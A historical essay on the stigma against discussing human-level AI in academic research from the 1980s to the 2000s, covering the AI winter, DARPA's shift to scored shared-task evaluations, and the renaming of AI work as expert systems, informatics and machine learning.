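# The stigma against talk of human-level AI in academic research, 1980s to 2000s

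## What researchers stopped saying, and why they had reason to be careful

From the late 1980s to about 2010, most academic researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) avoided saying that they meant to build machines as intelligent as people. The field's founders had stated that aim openly, as the leading AI companies do today. But according to many later accounts, researchers who stated it during this period risked ridicule. People still disagree about whether the reticence was sensible or a harmful taboo, partly because so much of the evidence consists of memories.

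The field has had this aim since it got its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, written in August 1955 and reprinted in AI Magazine half a century later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (2006) asked for two months and ten men to work on the conjecture that researchers could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. Self-improvement was one of their seven topics, and they wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably engage in it. For the summer itself, they promised only a significant advance on one or more of these problems.

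In 1991 Rodney Brooks, a robot builder at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that nobody talked any more about replicating "the full gamut of human intelligence". Instead he saw "a retreat into specialized subproblems" (quoted by the historian Thomas Haigh in *Between the Booms*, Communications of the ACM). Brooks thought nobody understood human intelligence well enough to cut it into parts that would later fit together, and he proposed starting with simple robots that act in the real world, as insects do.

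Brooks's remark is evidence of how researchers talked at the time, but he was promoting a rival programme, and taken literally the remark is false. *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991) appeared in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, according to the contents list at dblp, an online bibliography of computer science. Rosenbloom and his colleagues described a system with a small set of mechanisms for memory, decisions and goals that they hoped would underlie all intelligent behaviour. They compared human intelligence to a holy grail and called general intelligence their "ultimate goal", though they worked through an example of column subtraction. Brooks was describing a prevailing habit that some prominent researchers did not share.

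Human-level AI is a machine able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. A superhuman machine would clearly outperform people across most of that work. Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a few related tasks, such as reading handwritten postal codes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a label for human-level or broader machine intelligence. The label spread from about 2002 to distinguish that goal from the AI of the time, and researchers in the 1980s did not use it. The norm of modesty is the unwritten rule among academic AI researchers against claiming or discussing human-level AI as a serious research aim.

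### The record behind the caution

Brooks's contemporaries had inherited some very bad predictions. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, wrote that machines would be technically able to replace people in every organisational function in "much less than 25 years". The 25 years ended in 1985. Haigh quotes the forecast in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM.

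Researchers also had technical grounds for doubt. When they applied the new theory of computational complexity to planning, learning and reasoning, they found that many central problems were at least as hard as NP-complete problems, for which the computing time of every known method grows explosively in the worst case. Impressive demonstrations also failed to generalise. In 1971 Terry Winograd presented SHRDLU, a program that answered typed English questions about a simulated table of blocks and moved the blocks on command. Other researchers hoped its techniques would lead to a general understanding of language. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted SHRDLU's famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably even on its blocks.

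Researchers had also lost funding for pursuing the general goal. In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reported on AI to Britain's Science Research Council. He endorsed practical work on industrial automation and the use of computing to study the brain, but he opposed funding the ambitious work meant to unite the two in a new science of machine intelligence. A researcher could conclude from the report that only the narrower work was safe. The report has limited weight as a neutral verdict, because the council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. Haigh finds it unclear whether the report caused cuts anywhere else. He argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s, since membership of the main American interest group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, however,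 keeps to the conventional account of a first winter from the mid-1970s to 1980.

The boom that came next was in expert systems, programs that apply rules written down from human specialists. The most cited example, XCON, began with 480 rules for configuring computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Senator puts commercial investment in 1985 at around $1 billion. Governments also invested. Japan had its Fifth Generation project, and in 1983 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included self-driving military vehicles.

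### The panel of 1984

At the height of this boom, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel at its annual meeting on what would happen if it ended. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the transcript published the following year, records that Drew McDermott of Yale opened the session and brought up the phrase "AI winter", which he attributed to "some". Popular histories often credit the warning to Roger Schank, also of Yale, and Marvin Minsky, but Minsky was not on the panel. In McDermott's worst case, the military vehicles would fail to drive, the start-ups would all fail, funding for anything connected with AI would disappear, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He thought this unlikely, but to prevent it he wanted AI researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public.

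McDermott's advice comes close to stating the norm of modesty, and his reason for it was money. But he meant claims of every kind, including what vendors told business and the military about products. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University came closer to the subject of human-level AI. He recalled that only five years earlier, AI people had gone around talking about how they would clone the human mind. This had scared him because he thought their theories were too weak to support such talk.

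Other panellists saw less danger. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected government funding to continue and probably to grow. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had designed XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would turn against the whole field. In his experience customers asked for too little, and he did not think they expected super-intelligent programs any time soon.

Schank expected trouble from big companies that had staffed AI groups with people who barely knew the subject. He told of a property developer who believed that an expert system held everything a person knew and would be "just like a person". But his main fear, the opposite of McDermott's, was that expectations inside the field had become too low. He argued that researchers had forgotten that AI meant making machines intelligent, and that newcomers would come to think a doctorate meant building one more expert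 system. Schank was criticizing this retreat in 1984, when money was plentiful, so the crash cannot be the only cause of the retreat that Brooks complained of in 1991.

### What the winter did to universities

The crash followed McDermott's scenario fairly closely. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle, and its leaders moved computer research towards high-performance numerical computing. Companies that had bought expert systems to save on experts had to hire new experts to maintain the rules; by 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff for this. The market for the software shrank, and the makers of specialised AI workstations lost business to cheaper general-purpose machines. The term "AI winter" refers to this fall in funding, business and reputation. By 2010, mentions of artificial intelligence in the English texts searched by Google's Ngram Viewer had dropped to less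 than a third of their peak.

Universities suffered less than companies. According to Haigh, combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply, reached its low around 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. But he has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared from the curriculum, or that many established AI professors left for other parts of computer science. The model curriculum that the two main American computing societies issued in 1991 made AI and robotics one of ten subjects for every computer science student, though it gave them only nine lecture hours. Grants did become harder to get, by Haigh's account, which reduced the openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

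These findings differ in strength. The attendance figures are actual counts, but they include everyone at the AAAI meeting, which by 1984 had come to resemble a trade show. Some of those who had stopped coming by 1999 were presumably salesmen and investors, so the fall overstates the loss of scientists. The point about courses and professors rests on an absence of evidence, and Haigh himself calls the history of computer science teaching understudied. His account also draws mainly on the United States and Britain, and he notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

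Even so, the pattern suggests that junior researchers had more reason to watch their words. A tenured professor could probably wait out the AI winter, but doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers depended on the next grant, and the winter cut grant funding.

### Disbelief, lack of interest and penalty

Researchers may keep quiet about human-level AI because they do not believe it is near. They may believe it is possible but find other problems more interesting, or more likely to yield a result within a career. Or they may want to raise the subject but expect to lose grants, jobs or the respect of colleagues if they do. People often call all of this "stigma", though strictly the word means only the penalty in the last case. Each motive leads to the same silence, so the silence Brooks noticed is not enough to show which of them was at work.

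Dated forecasts are the best evidence of disbelief, especially when they are anonymous, because a person who fears ridicule may be less candid in a signed answer. Schank's remarks in 1984 are useful because he volunteered them. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him that he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could probably do it all in ten years. He now admitted that he had not, and that he might not manage it in fifty. He then urged the young people in the audience to work on those same problems. So a researcher could believe the goal was remote, care about it a great deal, and say both to a full hall.

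Lack of interest would show in choices that carried little risk, such as what professors did with tenure and unrestricted money, and which topics students picked when their supervisors left them free. The panel also offers some evidence. Schank said a DARPA representative had told him that the agency had more money for scientific research than there were researchers to spend it on. Companies were paying well for development, and Schank called doing science "the least appealing job on the market". Better offers are enough to explain that kind of exodus, even if nobody disapproved of the research. After the crash, sponsors could also narrow research without holding any view about human-level AI, by paying for specific applications and ranking the competing systems by a common score.

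Penalties are the hardest to establish. The strongest evidence would be a comparison of two people doing similar work, where the one who names the general goal fares worse. The next strongest would be referee reports, proposal rejections and hiring letters that give the goal as the reason, and a consistent gap between what researchers said in private and what they published. Evidence about the name of the field easily misleads, because a laboratory could avoid a discredited name even if it had only ever done narrow work. When Haigh writes that fallout from the winter had "stigmatized artificial intelligence", he is explaining why specialists in neural networks presented their work as machine learning or deep learning. Some groups also tried to drop the name before its reputation suffered. At the 1984 panel, a man from a large company said that his group was already trying to drop the term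 "AI", as part of what he called managing expectations.

In practice the motives mix. A grant committee that thinks human-level AI is centuries away will see an applicant who promises it in ten years as a crank or a salesman, and after Simon's forecasts it would have some reason to. Its refusal costs the applicant money, but it is also an ordinary judgment of a weak claim. Stigma becomes the better explanation where researchers who made no forecast, and asked only how one might work towards such machines or what would follow if they came, met the same reception as those who promised them by a certain date.

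Most of the testimony on that point is recollection, and much of it comes from people who later succeeded. They may remember the resistance as fiercer than it was, since that makes their persistence look better. People who dropped the subject, or left the field because of it, have written far fewer memoirs, and their absence biases the record toward understating the resistance.

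## How funding and scoring moved research to narrow tasks

AI researchers were complaining about inflated claims in their own field well before the boom of the 1980s. In April 1976 Drew McDermott, who opened the 1984 panel on a possible AI winter, published a short polemic called *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* in a newsletter for AI specialists. McDermott (1976) placed AI on the border of respectability "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He wrote that his colleagues responded to this charge with wounded dignity but were privately proud of exploring weird ideas, and he thought they were right to be.

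McDermott's best-known target was the "wishful mnemonic", a name inside a program that describes what the programmer hopes the code will do. In a passage Melanie Mitchell quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he argues that a researcher who calls his program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he set out to show and is most likely to mislead himself. Steve Shwartz, who worked with McDermott at Yale, gives as an example the General Problem Solver of 1959, a pioneering program that fell far short of its name. According to Shwartz's *Revisiting AI Meets Natural Stupidity* (2020), McDermott wanted humble, technical names instead.

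McDermott also mocked an imaginary researcher who lists the faults of version I of a program and then acts as though he had written version II. Paine (2009) describes this researcher in a blog post that borrows McDermott's title, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Reporting work this way discourages anyone else from building version II, because the problem now looks solved.

McDermott admitted making these mistakes himself. He was attacking claims about existing programs, so a researcher could accept everything he wrote and still want to build a machine that understands. Shwartz remembers that most colleagues seemed to agree with the paper but kept their terminology. That is one man's impression after more than forty years, but it is plausible because McDermott, unlike funding agencies, could not make researchers follow his advice.

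### Pierce's objection and IBM's reply

John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, made the objection that later shaped American funding. He chaired the committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop paying for machine translation. In 1969 he attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary by the linguist Mark Liberman, quotes the letter at length. Pierce accused the field of selling glamour to suckers. He wrote that its typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that the work had been "an experience, not an experiment" and gave nobody any sure knowledge.

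Pierce also argued that no machine could type whatever anyone said to it unless it had intelligence and a knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's. If so, promising general speech recognition was in effect promising something close to human-level AI. Liberman judges that the letter did even more damage than the report on translation. For about a decade, most American companies and universities stopped working on speech recognition or kept to very limited problems, such as recognising single words from a small vocabulary spoken by one known speaker.

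IBM kept working on general dictation. Fred Jelinek, an information theorist, joined its speech research in 1972 and led a group that made no attempt to give the machine a native speaker's knowledge. He joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, the group used a hidden Markov model to infer the intended word, partly from how likely one English word is to follow another. Estimating those likelihoods took a lot of text, and most of it came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary, but each sentence took a mainframe all night.

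The group's evaluation method influenced the rest of AI more than the model did. The group ran competing algorithms on the same test material, scored them the same way, and kept whichever did better. This answered Pierce's complaint about experience and experiment, and it let the group make progress on speech without taking a position on machine intelligence.

### DARPA asks for numbers

DARPA had long paid for language research on much looser terms. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a study based on interviews with language researchers, reports that senior and retired professors remembered "patient money" from the agency, with no deliverables and no statement of work. Researchers showed their work in small demonstrations. One recalled that the only performance metric was whether people gasped at seeing a machine do something new. The community was small enough for researchers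 to judge each other's work in conversation.

Kenneth Church, who was a graduate student at MIT in the late 1970s, calls this arrangement a pyramid system in Church and Hestness (2019), *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*. Each proposal promised more than the previous one, and at the end of each grant the field declared the old problems solved and moved on to something more ambitious. Promises like the unwritten version II of McDermott's imaginary researcher had become a way to raise money. When Church began work on labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech, people told him that this problem and the rest of syntax had already been solved, and that he should work on something harder.

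In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech-recognition programme at DARPA. He adopted the practice of comparing algorithms on a fixed task and extended it so that research groups competed too. Church and Hestness believe that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at that time. Liberman thinks DARPA at first mainly wanted to convince sceptics that the programme would avoid glamour and deceit. In an abstract for a 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, he says the method began as insurance against fraud.

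Liberman and Church took part in these events and approve of the outcome. Their accounts of motive are memories, though the scoring rules and data sets survive from the time. Researchers in text retrieval had already used shared tests since the 1960s, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces many of the method's principles to a 1959 doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters. DARPA's contribution was to make the method a condition of large grants.

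### How a shared task works

In a shared-task evaluation, competing teams run their systems on the same data, and the organisers rank them by the same score. *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Liberman, 2018) describes the procedure that DARPA used.

1. The organisers consult researchers, then define the task in detail and publish a plan for judging it.
2. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government measurement laboratory with no system of its own in the race, writes and publishes the scoring software.
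3. All teams receive the same training data, which are examples with the right answers attached, and a practice test.
4. The organisers hold back a second test. Teams see its questions only when the evaluation takes place, so a program cannot score well by memorising the answers.
5. The software scores each team's output, and the teams meet to compare results and explain their methods to DARPA and to one another.

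For speech recognition the usual score is the word error rate. A person first writes down what the speaker said, and this transcript is the reference. The software lines up the program's output with the reference in the way that needs the fewest corrections, and counts wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and extra words (insertions):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

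Suppose the speaker says "the captain asked the crew to check the fuel in both tanks before the ship left the harbour on Monday", and the program prints "the captain asked the crew to check the fool in both tanks before ship left the old harbour on Sunday". The program has made two substitutions ("fool" for "fuel" and "Sunday" for "Monday"), one deletion ("the" before "ship") and one insertion ("old"). The speaker said 20 words, so the word error rate is (2 + 1 + 1) / 20, or 20%. A program that makes only three errors scores 15% and ranks higher.

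The formula counts all errors equally. Writing "Sunday" for "Monday" could make someone miss the ship, while dropping "the" would do no harm, but each adds 5 percentage points. The formula also doesn't measure whether a program knows what a captain is. A program that uses such knowledge to choose "fuel" over "fool" gets one more word right, but a program that makes the same choice using simple counts of neighbouring words scores just as well and is usually much easier to build.

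DARPA soon paid for similar contests on written text. In the Message Understanding Conferences, which began in 1987, programs extracted specified facts from short reports. By 1991 the reports were news stories about terrorism in Latin America, and programs had to fill in a form with details such as the attackers, victims and place. McDermott had objected to words like "understanding", but the word had a definite meaning here because the organisers could count the correctly filled slots. In 1992 NIST began the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), also with DARPA's support, to test programs that search large collections of documents.

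Retrieval needs two scores because a program can return irrelevant documents or miss relevant ones. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that are returned. If a collection holds ten relevant documents and a program returns eight documents, six of them relevant, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Organisers who want a single ranking can combine the two in the F-measure, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 67% here. Church and Hestness point out that a single figure makes it easy to produce a league table, and that such tables rarely show which differences are too small to matter.

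### Why general intelligence had no row in the table

A researcher whose machine had some general intelligence could have entered it in one of these contests only as a speech recogniser or a search program. To score its general intelligence, the organisers would have needed a set of tasks that fairly represented human intellectual work, with data and right answers for each, and nobody had agreed on such a set. In the Turing test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. The test covers almost any subject, but the verdict varies with the judge, and a team cannot run it overnight to check whether a change to the program helped.

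Breadth can be scored. Computer makers faced a related problem in the late 1980s, when each vendor advertised the figures that suited its own machines. They responded in 1988 with SPEC, a suite of varied programs, which Church and Hestness describe. Vendors reported how many times faster than a baseline machine their computer ran each program, and combined these ratios in a geometric mean, which rewards general-purpose machines. For two programs, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two ratios. A computer that runs both programs 4 times faster scores 4, while one that is 9 times faster on one program and no faster on the other scores 3, though its ordinary average is 5.

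But any commercial computer could run all the programs in the suite. No single AI system of the time could transcribe speech, search a library and plan a route, so a broad AI contest would have had no serious entrants. In 2019, Church and Hestness wrote that AI had only recently begun to move towards results tables covering many tasks, with general-purpose language models such as BERT and GPT.

Human-level AI could therefore drop out of funded research without anyone forbidding the goal or ridiculing the researchers who pursued it. Applicants could still mention it in the opening paragraph of a proposal. But programme managers had to show sceptical superiors that the previous year's money had produced something, and they could do so with a falling error rate. Work towards a general machine produced no comparable figure, so managers had little to defend it with, whatever they privately thought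 of the aim.

### How researchers came round

Many researchers disliked the new regime. Liberman recalls them saying it was like being back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested over and over. People who shared Pierce's doubts objected that no amount of measuring would turn water into petrol. Attitudes changed once teams noticed they could run the published scoring software themselves. Researchers who had complained about two tests a year began testing their own programs every hour, and many groups joined the evaluations without DARPA funding.

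The contests also changed which methods people used. Speech and text are full of ambiguities, and Liberman compares a program that must choose one reading of each to a gambler. Programs that estimate the odds from large amounts of data tend to win. Bob Moore, a specialist in formal grammars, first heard Jelinek speak in 1984 and was sure that the statistical approach could not be useful. He says in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that he gradually changed his mind, partly through the DARPA meetings he began attending about five years later.

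Eugene Charniak, the Yale colleague who had once told Roger Schank that he was promising too much, went through a similar conversion. In 2006, at a Dartmouth College conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, he said, "Statistics has taken over natural language processing because it works." Church recalled that Charniak opened a lecture for a lifetime achievement award with a timeline of his career, marked in the middle with an "S" for statistics. Charniak said that the first half was "BS" and that he would discuss only the second.

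Charniak was right by the measure the field had adopted, since statistical systems made fewer errors. By the end of the 1990s, people could buy dictation software that produced usable text on a home computer. But a system can transcribe speech well without being a step towards a machine that understands it, so these results left open whether work on such tasks would lead to human-level AI.

### The same turn in machine learning

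Machine learning, the study of programs that improve with experience, also moved toward narrow tasks, with less pressure from DARPA. In 1987 David Aha and fellow students at the University of California, Irvine (UCI) began an archive of data sets that other researchers could copy. A typical data set was a table in which each row described one case, such as a patient, and gave some measurements and the correct answer, such as the diagnosis. Researchers trained a program on some of the rows and counted how often it predicted the answer correctly for the others. A student could now compare a new algorithm with older ones without collecting any data.

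Pat Langley, the founding editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, argued for working this way in his 1988 editorial *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*. He urged researchers to run controlled experiments, changing the algorithm or the data and measuring the effect on performance.

Paul Cohen of the University of Massachusetts surveyed AI research by reading 150 papers from the 1990 AAAI conference, and published the results in *AI Magazine* in 1991. Only 42% of the papers reported running a program on more than one example, 30% demonstrated performance in some way, and 21% stated a hypothesis or made a prediction. He found two camps, one that analysed formal models and one that built systems, and thought each was incomplete without the other's methods.

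Cohen's figures are among the firmest evidence on the period because he counted published papers rather than relying on anyone's memory. They also make it hard to blame scoring for the whole retreat from the general goal. Most papers at the main American conference in 1990 still contained no demonstration of performance, and Schank complained about the retreat two years before Wayne's programme. Researchers had evidently begun to specialise for other reasons, including the technical difficulty of the larger problem. Scoring came later and gave them more reason to stay with narrow problems. Church remembers that evaluation sections were unusual in language research papers in the early 1990s but had become the norm ten years later.

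Langley came to regret part of what followed. In *The Changing Science of Machine Learning* (2011), he complained that the field had concentrated on predicting a category or a number and had largely abandoned its early interest in how machines might learn to reason, solve problems and use language. He partly blamed the experimental movement he had championed and the ready supply of data sets. The layout of the data helps explain the shift, because filling in the last column of a table of patients cannot test whether a program has learned to plan a journey or follow a conversation.

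### What the field gained and lost

The gains were large. Shared data and a clear task let small groups enter a field that had been limited to a few American institutions. The winning team had to explain its method, so the others could build on it the next year. Liberman says that error rates on such tasks generally fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach some limit, mostly through many small improvements. If the error rate fell by 10% a year, it would drop from 40% to about 14% in a decade. DARPA could show critics this steady progress and keep funding the work for decades, even before there was a profitable product. The hidden test also kept teams from declaring a problem solved while their programs still got a third of the words wrong.

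Exaggeration continued, however. Mitchell argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that wishful mnemonics, names that suggest human abilities, moved from programs to tests. Once a data set is called a test of "reading" or "question answering", a good score on it leads to headlines about computers that read better than people. Church and Hestness add that systems often do much worse on the real tasks sponsors care about than in academic contests.

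The shift to narrow tasks mainly hurt researchers who wanted to build integrated systems, which combine several abilities in one machine. For example, a robot might have to hear a request, find an object, plan a path, grasp the object and bring it back. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the robot completes the whole errand only about 59% of the time. Systems built for just one step will probably beat the robot at that step, and if no other robot has attempted the whole errand, there is no earlier score to compare it with. A referee who looks for an improvement on the best published score won't find one, however interesting the robot is.

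Church, who helped lead the movement toward statistical work, has expressed similar misgivings. He wrote in 2011 that he and his allies had wanted only to make room for such work, but had succeeded so well that "there is no longer much room for anything else". Koch and Peterson, quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), argue that when scientists can win prestige only by beating the best score, the safest choice is to make small improvements to proven methods. They are describing the deep-learning boom after about 2014, but the incentive already existed in the 1990s. Both claims are judgments about incentives, not counts of rejected papers, and the Soar group did publish its general architecture in a leading journal in 1991. Established researchers could still work on general systems and defend that work in public, as Nils Nilsson of Stanford did when he protested against the preference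 for special-purpose systems.

The pressure seems to have grown after Anthony Tether became director of DARPA in 2001. One researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* remembered the agency's earlier grants as money for crazy ideas that just might be a breakthrough. Under Tether, the researcher said, the attitude was "show me the metrics", and DARPA ran the metrics every year. To apply for a grant judged this way, a group with a fifteen-year plan for a general machine had to find some part of the plan that would improve measurably within twelve months.

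## How AI work came to be called something else

In 1984 Drew McDermott imagined researchers hurriedly renaming their projects after a crash, and much AI research did go by other names in the following decades. Some researchers chose a new name to escape a bad reputation, and only these cases are evidence of stigma. Others used a different name because they had different methods and belonged to a different research community, or because their university had merged its departments.

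Researchers had picked names with an audience in mind from the start. Shortly before the Dartmouth summer project, John McCarthy edited a book with the mathematician Claude Shannon, who insisted on the title *Automata Studies* because he found the alternatives too flashy. Most of the papers submitted were narrowly mathematical, and McCarthy was unenthusiastic about them. *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* (Artzi, 2025) quotes histories saying that he then pressed for "artificial intelligence" to attract work on language and games. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon preferred "complex information processing". *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) calls McCarthy's phrase a marketing term, meant to appeal to the funding agency and to distance the work from cybernetics, a neighbouring field led by Norbert Wiener. Artzi found only conventional academic marketing in the story, despite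 hoping to find something nefarious. A change of name alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone was ashamed of the old one.

### Knowledge-based systems and business rules

In 1983 the British government started the Alvey programme, which it funded jointly with industry, to support computing research in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT master's thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, lists software engineering, speech technology and knowledge-based systems among the programme's research areas. The AI work came under knowledge-based systems, whose full name was "intelligent knowledge-based systems", or IKBS. The term covered expert systems and similar programs, which store facts and rules about a subject separately from the code that draws conclusions from them.

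The timing suggests that reputation played a part. Ten years earlier, the Lighthill report had given Britain's Science Research Council grounds to withdraw money from AI, and the same council, slightly renamed, was one of Alvey's sponsors. But in a passage that Artzi quotes, Margaret Boden, a British historian of cognitive science, writes that people dreamt up "knowledge-based systems" because they mistakenly believed the phrase raised fewer philosophical problems. This reason is closer to the norm of modesty, since saying that a program holds knowledge about blood infections does not obviously imply that it has a mind. The British label only partly hid the connection to AI, though, because it kept the word "intelligent".

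"Expert systems" had a similar use in the United States. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, promoters in the 1980s often offered the term as a less controversial brand than artificial intelligence. They did this at the height of the boom, before the AI winter that followed, so they were avoiding an argument about machine minds or the memory of earlier promises.

In the texts behind Google's Ngram Viewer, "expert systems" and "artificial intelligence" were equally common at their peak in the late 1980s. Both then declined, and "expert systems" declined faster. This suggests that "expert systems" did not also serve as a safer name for AI work during the AI winter. If it had, its use should have grown as that of "artificial intelligence" shrank. However, counts of phrases in print can't show what any particular group called itself. Tracking the same laboratories' grant titles and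 job advertisements from year to year would provide better evidence.

Companies kept using rule-based programs under new names. Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM describes how companies in the 1990s rebranded the basic idea of the expert system as "business logic" when they began to spread programs over several linked computers. Later products used the phrase "business rules". The technique had changed little, so a natural explanation for the new names is that companies wanted to escape AI's reputation.

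Phillips offers a more practical explanation. She interviewed more than twenty people connected with the industry and concluded that expert-system firms had spent far too much time talking about AI to customers who wanted a problem solved quickly and cheaply. Many of the products were also written in Lisp, a programming language popular in AI laboratories but known to few corporate computer departments. Connecting these products to a company's databases required programmers who were scarce and expensive, and firms that moved early to ordinary languages did better. By the mid-1990s, a vendor who had stopped mentioning AI may well have been selling a more useful program. The new name also suited much of what the programs contained, because a rule such as "orders above £50 travel free" is company policy and can be found without interviewing an expert.

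### Informatics and computational intelligence

Edinburgh, where Donald Michie had built his laboratory, had a department of artificial intelligence until 1998, when the university merged it with the departments of computer science and cognitive science to form the School of Informatics. The new name is weak evidence of a retreat from AI. "Informatics" was already the usual word for computer science in much of Europe, and the school needed a name that did not belong to one of the merged departments. The university also continued to award degrees in AI.

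Administrative reorganisation is the best explanation for the change of name at Edinburgh, though it may not be complete. Edinburgh could have kept both names, as MIT did when it merged its AI laboratory with its computer science laboratory in 2003.

"Computational intelligence" began mainly as a name for methods different from those of mainstream AI. In 1994 the IEEE, an international engineering society, held its first World Congress on Computational Intelligence. It brought together specialists in neural networks, fuzzy logic (reasoning with degrees of truth) and evolutionary computation (improving a set of candidate solutions by recombining the best of them). That year James Bezdek, a specialist in fuzzy systems, defined a computationally intelligent system as one that works on numerical data and does not use knowledge in the AI researchers' sense of the word.

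Four years later David Poole, Alan Mackworth and Randy Goebel gave the same name to a textbook subtitled *A Logical Approach*, which taught much of what Bezdek had excluded. They complained that "artificial intelligence" confused people, who asked whether it was real intelligence. Researchers with nearly opposite methods adopted one name within a few years. The reasons they gave in print had nothing to do with the AI winter, but authors rarely admit in print that they are trying to avoid a stigma.

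### Machine learning, deep learning and big data

The phrase "machine learning" was decades older than the AI winter. Haigh cites the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who found that many researchers in the 1950s and 1960s already defined themselves by machine learning or pattern recognition. Many of them worked in engineering schools, and Mendon-Plasek regards them as a largely separate community that was never a branch of AI.

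Neural network research, for example, became more firmly separated from AI. A neural network is a set of simple units joined by adjustable weights, and training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of networks with a single layer of weights. By the 1980s the main AI textbooks dealt only with symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit statements and rules. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich dismissed neural networks in two sentences, saying that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had achieved any success.

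In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a workable way to train neural networks with several layers. Rumelhart worked in a psychology department, and much of the later revival also took place outside the leading AI laboratories. Neural network researchers got their own conference in 1987, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, and by the 2010s it was much larger than the AAAI meeting.

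Haigh attributes neural-network specialists' reluctance to use the name AI partly to the fallout from the winter and partly to the dominance of symbolic AI in groups such as the AAAI, which made the specialists more comfortable elsewhere. The second cause was a kind of rejection of their method from within AI. A researcher who had seen her subject dismissed in the standard textbooks had little reason to call it AI, whatever outsiders thought of AI and whether or not she hoped to build a human-level machine.

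According to Haigh, the British computer scientist Michael Wooldridge was chairing the main European AI conference in 2011 when he invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee, which selects the papers. Few were interested. Wooldridge told the story in a book he published ten years later, and several motives could explain their response. Committee work is unpaid, the invited researchers already had larger conferences of their own, and most of the submissions would have used methods they did not follow. Although the episode is good evidence that the two communities were separate, it does little to show that anyone feared the name "AI". It also suggests that the organisers of AI conferences by then wanted to include the people whom the textbooks had once left out.

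"Deep learning" and "big data" at least described something technical, and were more informative than "AI" to someone who knew the field. Hinton used "deep learning" for networks with many intermediate layers. "Big data" referred to the enormous collections of examples that such systems needed. The linguist Yorick Wilks described the move from elaborate programming to extensive training data as "big data, small program".

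Even before the AI winter, institutions could call the same kind of work by different names. In the 1970s, DARPA classed its speech recognition research as AI, while Fred Jelinek's group at IBM did not think of its own speech research as AI.

Stephanie Dick, a historian whose essay Artzi summarises, argues that the name "AI" took over machine learning from outside, through funding initiatives and communication with the public, and that researchers did not willingly adopt it. This suggests they had not merely been waiting for the old name to recover its reputation, since they would then probably have reclaimed it themselves.

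### The "wild-eyed dreamers"

The best-known sentence about avoiding the name comes from a New York Times article, *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* (Markoff, 2005). It says that at the field's low point some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of being "viewed as wild-eyed dreamers". John Markoff was covering a race organised by DARPA in October 2005, in which five robot vehicles completed a 132-mile course in the Nevada desert and a car from Stanford won.

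Markoff identifies nobody who avoided the term AI and gives no number, so his sentence is best read as a summary of what people in the field were saying. John McCarthy may have been one of those people, but the remark Markoff quoted from him suggests otherwise. McCarthy said that the interest of journalists and investors had fluctuated wildly, while AI itself had continued throughout with the support of government agencies. Markoff was describing an earlier period, in an article about the field's recovery, though popular accounts sometimes cite his sentence as evidence that researchers still shunned the name in 2005.

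Alan Mackworth, by then president of the AAAI, told another newspaper reporter the same month that "people were embarrassed to call themselves AI researchers" (Boyd 2005, *Winning car needs no driver*). Mackworth was well placed to know, but he was speaking from memory about unnamed colleagues. He blamed technical failure after early optimism ("we hit a brick wall") and said the name was coming back because researchers had got better at the science. He had co-written the 1998 textbook *Computational Intelligence*, and this embarrassment may have been among the reasons for its title.

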